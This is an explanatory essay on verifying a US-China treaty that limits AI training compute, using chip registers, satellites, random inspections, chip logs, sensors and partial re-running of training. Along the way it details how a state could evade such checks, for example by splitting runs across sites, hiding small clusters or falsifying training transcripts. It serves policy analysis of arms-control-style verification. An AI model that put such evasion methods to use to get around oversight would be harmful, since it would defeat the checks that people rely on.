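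*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact would not require trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The table uses invented numbers for how one country values each outcome. The first column treats superintelligence only as a prize. In the second, any race also carries a 10% chance of a disaster that the country values at −50, so every outcome in which anyone races is worth 5 less. If a country detects cheating in time, both sides return to an open race.

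| Outcome for one country | Danger ignored | With a 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| It races in secret, no chance of detection | 10 | 5 |
| It races in secret, 25% chance of detection | 8 | 3 |
| It races in secret, 75% chance of detection | 4 | −1 |
| Both race openly | 2 | −3 |
| It restrains while its rival races undetected | 0 | −5 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects a breach in time. When leaders ignore the danger, mutual restraint is stable if

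6 ≥ 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*

which means that *p* must be at least 50%. If both governments believe in the danger, neither has a reason to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, even with no monitoring at all. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because −3 is better than −5. Without monitoring, each country should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other is doing so.

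The terms of the deal matter as much as the monitoring, because a fairer deal or a shared fear of disaster could make up for weaker inspections. Suppose a freeze gives China a payoff of only 3, because China would stay behind. If China ignores the danger, the United States must be able to detect 87.5% of breaches instead of 50%. If China believes in the danger, detecting 25% is enough.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as if it fully believed in the danger of superintelligence. Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown.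 Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

Amodei is the best-known advocate of securing a lead over China first. He argues that a larger lead would give democracies the "breathing room" to slow down, since a country that is barely ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped to test its models. A lead could also make a deal more likely by making an open race less attractive to China. If China expected a payoff of 0 from such a race instead of 2, the required detection rate in the last example would fall from 87.5% to 70%. Salib and Goldstein's throttling could work the same way.

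Aaron Scher and his co-authors argue that racing makes an agreement harder to reach. While the two countries compete, chips spread to more places, training gets cheaper and governments may build secret facilities. Companies may also produce models that are dangerous even to run. Each of these changes makes cheating harder to detect. A lead may lower the detection rate a deal needs, but racing to extend that lead also lowers the rate inspectors can achieve.

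Scher's argument is the stronger one for anyone who wants a treaty. The United States has had years of chip controls and far more computing power, yet its lead is still only about half a year, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. The nuclear precedent also gives little reason to wait for a bigger lead. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but the two agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

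## Checking a limit on AI training in the United States and China

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing used to train any AI model, each would have to check whether the other was obeying. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for doing this that later proposals have built on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained.) In this system, chips log their work, developers keep records that inspectors can check against the logs, and governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

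Such designs focus on chips because inspectors can count them, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. Inspectors have to check that declared data centres do only what their owners report, and they also have to look for undeclared ones. Most of the tools for checking a known site are useless for finding a hidden one.

### The hardware a forbidden run needs

Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that achieves 40% of that speed in practice. To perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs

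10²⁴ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290 chips

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The limits below cover the range that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found in four published proposals.

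| Size of run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Could a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Yes, in an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | Only with great effort |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | Almost certainly not |

A violator can make a training run less conspicuous by running it more slowly or splitting it across sites. Over a full year, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 chips and 10 MW. A 40 MW run could be divided among ten sites of 4 MW each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to train across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a treaty that monitored only the largest data centres might not be enough.

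### Six kinds of check

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals to the rival | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | Chips that go to undeclared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Sales records exist, but no shared register |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared sites | Little that spying would miss | Works above about 10 MW |
| Inspections | Extra chips, tampering and hidden rooms at known sites | Layout, equipment and suppliers | Routine in nuclear and chemical plants, untried for AI |
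| Network limits and sensors | Undeclared work on declared chips | Traffic and power use, and perhaps data | Designs and early tests |
| Training records that inspectors partly re-run | False accounts of a training run | Models, data and code, unless a sealed system protects them | Research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose | Could start within a year |

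In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that states should combine several largely independent methods, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. But they point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the weakest checks. Excellent sensors in declared data centres would be little help if the other side could easily build a secret one.

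### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory the chips need, and TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this method to still work even if the treaty sets a low limit, because inspectors would track every chip, whatever the size of its cluster.

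Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the unexplained total to about a million, which would still be enough for 34 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

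Some of the missing chips are in China illegally. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for 15 such runs at once. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would provide evidence that someone had broken American law. A treaty would therefore probably need an amnesty, which many in Congress would dislike.

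American supply records also leave out the chips that China makes for itself, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Beijing would have to declare its factories' output and let someone check it. An American inspector who counted the silicon wafers going in and the working chips coming out could calculate how well the factories perform, and Washington could use that knowledge to aim its export controls. An international inspector who reported only the total would reveal less. The problem will grow if Chinese developers replace foreign chips with Huawei's. Analysts quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* think Huawei's chips could partly fill the gap by 2027.

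Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and according to Lin, Moonshot and Alibaba depend on this more than some of their competitors. Under the American rule of November 2026, foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). VOA's Ukrainian service reports that the rule applies above a threshold of roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. This is close to the 290 chips in the example, so records created under the rule could help to check even a low limit. Only Washington will have these records, however, and a treaty would have to require American companies to report the computing they rent abroad too.

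Investigators can take years to trace a diverted chip. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The inquiry was still open in November 2026, when Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

### Asking a chip where it is

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exporters to check whether chips have gone where they should not. Possible methods include site inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

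With a location signal, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers can narrow down the area. The method can show that a chip sold to Brazil has not moved to China, but not what the chip is computing. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and the only sign would be that it stops replying.

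The American chip industry calls such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing. The industry's objection may therefore be more about cost and lost sales than about technology.

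Beijing has already objected to the idea. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected hidden functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any way for outsiders to control them. A location check that Washington imposes to stop smuggling looks like surveillance to Beijing, but it might accept one that both countries had designed and that was used on American chips as well.

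### Looking for a hidden data centre

Analysts can spot data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

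Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, satellites have little chance of finding the three containers that could hold the hardware for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

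Electricity records could provide some evidence, because data centres use power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the suspected state would have to hand over the records. China's main grid companies are state-owned. A government could also generate the power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 38 MW of electricity.

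Hiding a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be difficult but possible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. Hiding a run gets easier each year because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, a run that takes 38 MW today will need less than 10 MW in about three years.

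### What random inspections can catch

Suppose China declares 200 data centres, four of which are breaking the limit, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They miss all four with a probability of

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 65%

They therefore have about a 35% chance of visiting at least one, which rises to 72% over three independent rounds. They have no chance of visiting a site that China has not declared, however many rounds they make.

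China could lower its chance of being caught by breaking the rule at only one site, since a single large data centre can hold 29,000 chips. Inspectors would then have a 10% chance of finding the violation in one round of visits, and a 27% chance over three rounds. But they could concentrate on large sites. If only 25 of the 200 sites could hold that many chips, 20 visits to those sites would give inspectors an 80% chance of finding the violation.

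Inspections must be random or come at very short notice. New START inspectors named the base they would inspect only after they had landed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the American bill requires only "periodic" audits, which might give an owner time to remove chips before the visit.

These calculations assume that inspectors will recognise a breach at any site they enter. But racks of chips look the same whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers, look for tampering and check the building's plans for hidden rooms. They need other evidence to establish how the chips have been used.

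Shavit would have the inspectors select individual chips and read their logs. Let *x* be the share of a company's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and *e* the chance that the log of such a chip contains evidence of it. For a probability *p* of catching the company, the inspectors must check

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *ex*)

chips. Shavit's assumptions put *e* at about 95%. If a company with 100,000 chips spreads a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over a year, it uses 7.9% of them, and inspectors need to sample only about 30 chips during the year for a 90% chance of success. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP they need to sample about 3,100. Strictly, the calculation applies to the part of a run above the limit, because a log from before that point proves nothing.

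Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could police a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a stock of ten million chips, and the world now has about twice as many, so the inspectorate might need to be twice as large. It would still cost little compared with the data centres. An owner concerned about security could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and take the servers to a neutral inspection site, instead of admitting foreigners to its data centre.

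### Network limits and sensors

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, while a chip answering a question can send its user just a few lines of text. A treaty could therefore cap the speed of the connections between groups of chips. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, two groups could exchange a full update in 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second. Over a link of one gigabit a second, the exchange would take more than four hours, and training can require many thousands of updates. However, developers are learning to train with much less communication, which would make such a cap less effective.

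Network taps would record some of the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the owner's account of what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would compute a hash of everything entering or leaving a cluster. A hash is a short code that does not disclose the data but lets the owner prove later that a file it presents is the one that passed through the gateway. The device is still a schematic design. Watching the traffic between individual chips would be harder, and Baker and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the networking hardware.

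Other sensors would measure electricity use, heat or electromagnetic signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary service and work unrelated to AI. The tests included training disguised as ordinary service. A treaty would require reliable results in halls with thousands of chips, even if their owners tried to hide training.

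Even sensors that could account for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips would leave the work of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, but would need about 19 months for one of 10²⁶. Sensors are therefore much better suited to checking a high limit than a low one.

### Re-running part of a training run

Shavit's logs would record what a chip was training. At random moments, the chip would store a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could choose a segment of the run, repeat it on computers they trusted, and check whether the result matched the transcript and the chip's log.

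Re-running can expose a developer that disguises one large run as several small ones. Suppose it divides a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP into ten and declares each part as a separate model. A new model should start from random values. Inspectors who repeated the first steps of each declared run would discover that nine had started from an already trained model.

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only part of it. If a developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments in a transcript, inspectors who repeated 40 segments at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one falsified segment, using 4% of the original computing.

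The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that repeating the same training on different equipment does not give exactly the same model, because small differences in software alter the arithmetic. The hashes will differ even if the developer is honest. Inspectors would have to accept a close enough result, and a skilled cheat might construct a false transcript within the tolerance. Nobody has yet built such checks for the largest training runs.

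Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell from a chip's operation whether it is training a model. He would exempt some chips until researchers find a way to tell, but a violator could use the exempt chips to hide a training run.

### Staff who might talk

A large training run needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each person who knew about a breach had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a group of 287 would produce at least one report 94% of the time, compared with 18% for a group of 20. A government would therefore keep a secret project small and choose loyal staff, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

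The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would protect them from their employers, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would need protection from the state. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that nobody attracts attention by asking for one. Beijing could still punish people after the inspectors left, so silence from employees is weak evidence that an authoritarian government is complying.

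Interviews may work better, because inspectors can question people on the same project separately and compare their answers. National intelligence agencies can also look for leaks without the other state's permission. Scher and Thiergart think both methods could be ready in less than a year.

### Hardware that neither side trusts

A log is useful only if inspectors can trust the chip that recorded it. China would worry that an American chip was also sending data to American intelligence, or that Washington could switch it off. The United States would worry that a Huawei chip's log omitted forbidden work. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

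Some chips already have useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features have a poor record against attackers. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw built into the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

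For this reason, both Baker et al. and Harack et al. see advantages in separate monitoring devices. Power meters and network taps don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together in an older factory, using a simple published design. Each side could then take some of the devices apart. If someone had altered 10 of 200 devices, engineers who dismantled 40 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one altered device, provided they could recognise the alteration.

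The computers that re-run training need stronger protection because they handle the models. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. A developer would send in encrypted records, and the computers would run tests that both countries had agreed on and release only the result. The host country could seize the equipment if the treaty collapsed, so a third country that both trust would be the natural choice. However, any security flaw in the data centre would expose both countries' most valuable models at once.

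China would probably prefer neutral inspectors to American ones, as it does in its chemical plants, because neutral inspectors would be less likely to pass what they saw to a rival's armed forces. But a neutral inspector could still take secrets to an AI developer, and most people who know how the largest AI data centres work have been employed by the companies that run them. An inspectorate would have to train its own specialists, and perhaps bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave.

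### Military data centres

Armed forces run AI on secret data, and a data centre's location may also be secret. Either government could move a forbidden training run to a military base if a treaty exempted such sites, but inspectors might learn about war plans, intelligence sources or targets if the treaty covered them fully.

One compromise would let each country's military keep a fixed number of unmonitored chips, perhaps 5,000. That many chips could perform a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, so the allowance would make a limit that low meaningless. It would be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the chips would take about 19 months to reach, or less if they were newer. But each side would still have to prove that its military had no more than its allowance, which would again require counting chips.

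Harack and colleagues suggest another approach, in which inspectors would check data centres built in containers and seal them with monitoring equipment inside. The armed forces would then move the containers to undisclosed places. The idea resembles New START's rules for mobile missiles, which let inspectors count weapons without following them everywhere. It still needs research, particularly on how to monitor a sealed container without revealing where it is. For now, both governments could make a later agreement easier by keeping ordinary AI data centres away from sensitive bases.

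### Small trials and the time they would save

The two governments could test much of this before agreeing to any limit. Each could set up a cluster of perhaps 100 chips, with no valuable models on it, and install the same jointly built sensors. Each would then try to hide a small training run from the other's inspectors. A failure would do no harm and would show which methods to abandon. Trials of this size would not show whether the sensors work in a hall with 29,000 chips, but they would give American and Chinese engineers some experience of working together.

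Private groups have begun to prepare for such checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot system, still under construction, that combines network taps with re-running. Amodo has an interest in promoting this research because it makes equipment for it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The dialogue would be a reasonable place to start, though its agenda so far has been about risks and incidents.

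Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought governments might develop and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that a determined state could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. These are expert judgements, not based on experience with a comparable system, and the shorter estimates assume more political commitment than either government has shown.

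A pause would be hard to sustain for five years without inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep acquiring chips. The more chips they have, the faster a secret project could match the most capable models from before the pause, and the less time the other side would have to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. That number depends on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is convincing. It suggests that governments should build the checking system before they need a pause, or limit the growth in chips as part of the pause.

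Better algorithms cause a similar problem for any limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, and chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, the power needed falls by a factor of almost five annually. A training run that needs 38 MW today would need less than 10 MW within a year. Within three years it would need about 0.3 MW, and inspectors would be searching satellite images for hardware that fits in three shipping containers.

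Baker and colleagues accept that no such system could keep a given ability out of reach for ever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. A chip register would help for longer than satellites because it does not depend on the size of a building, but it would have to start early, while few chips are unaccounted for. On the same trend, a hidden cluster of 290 chips still running after four years could do what takes more than 23,000 today.
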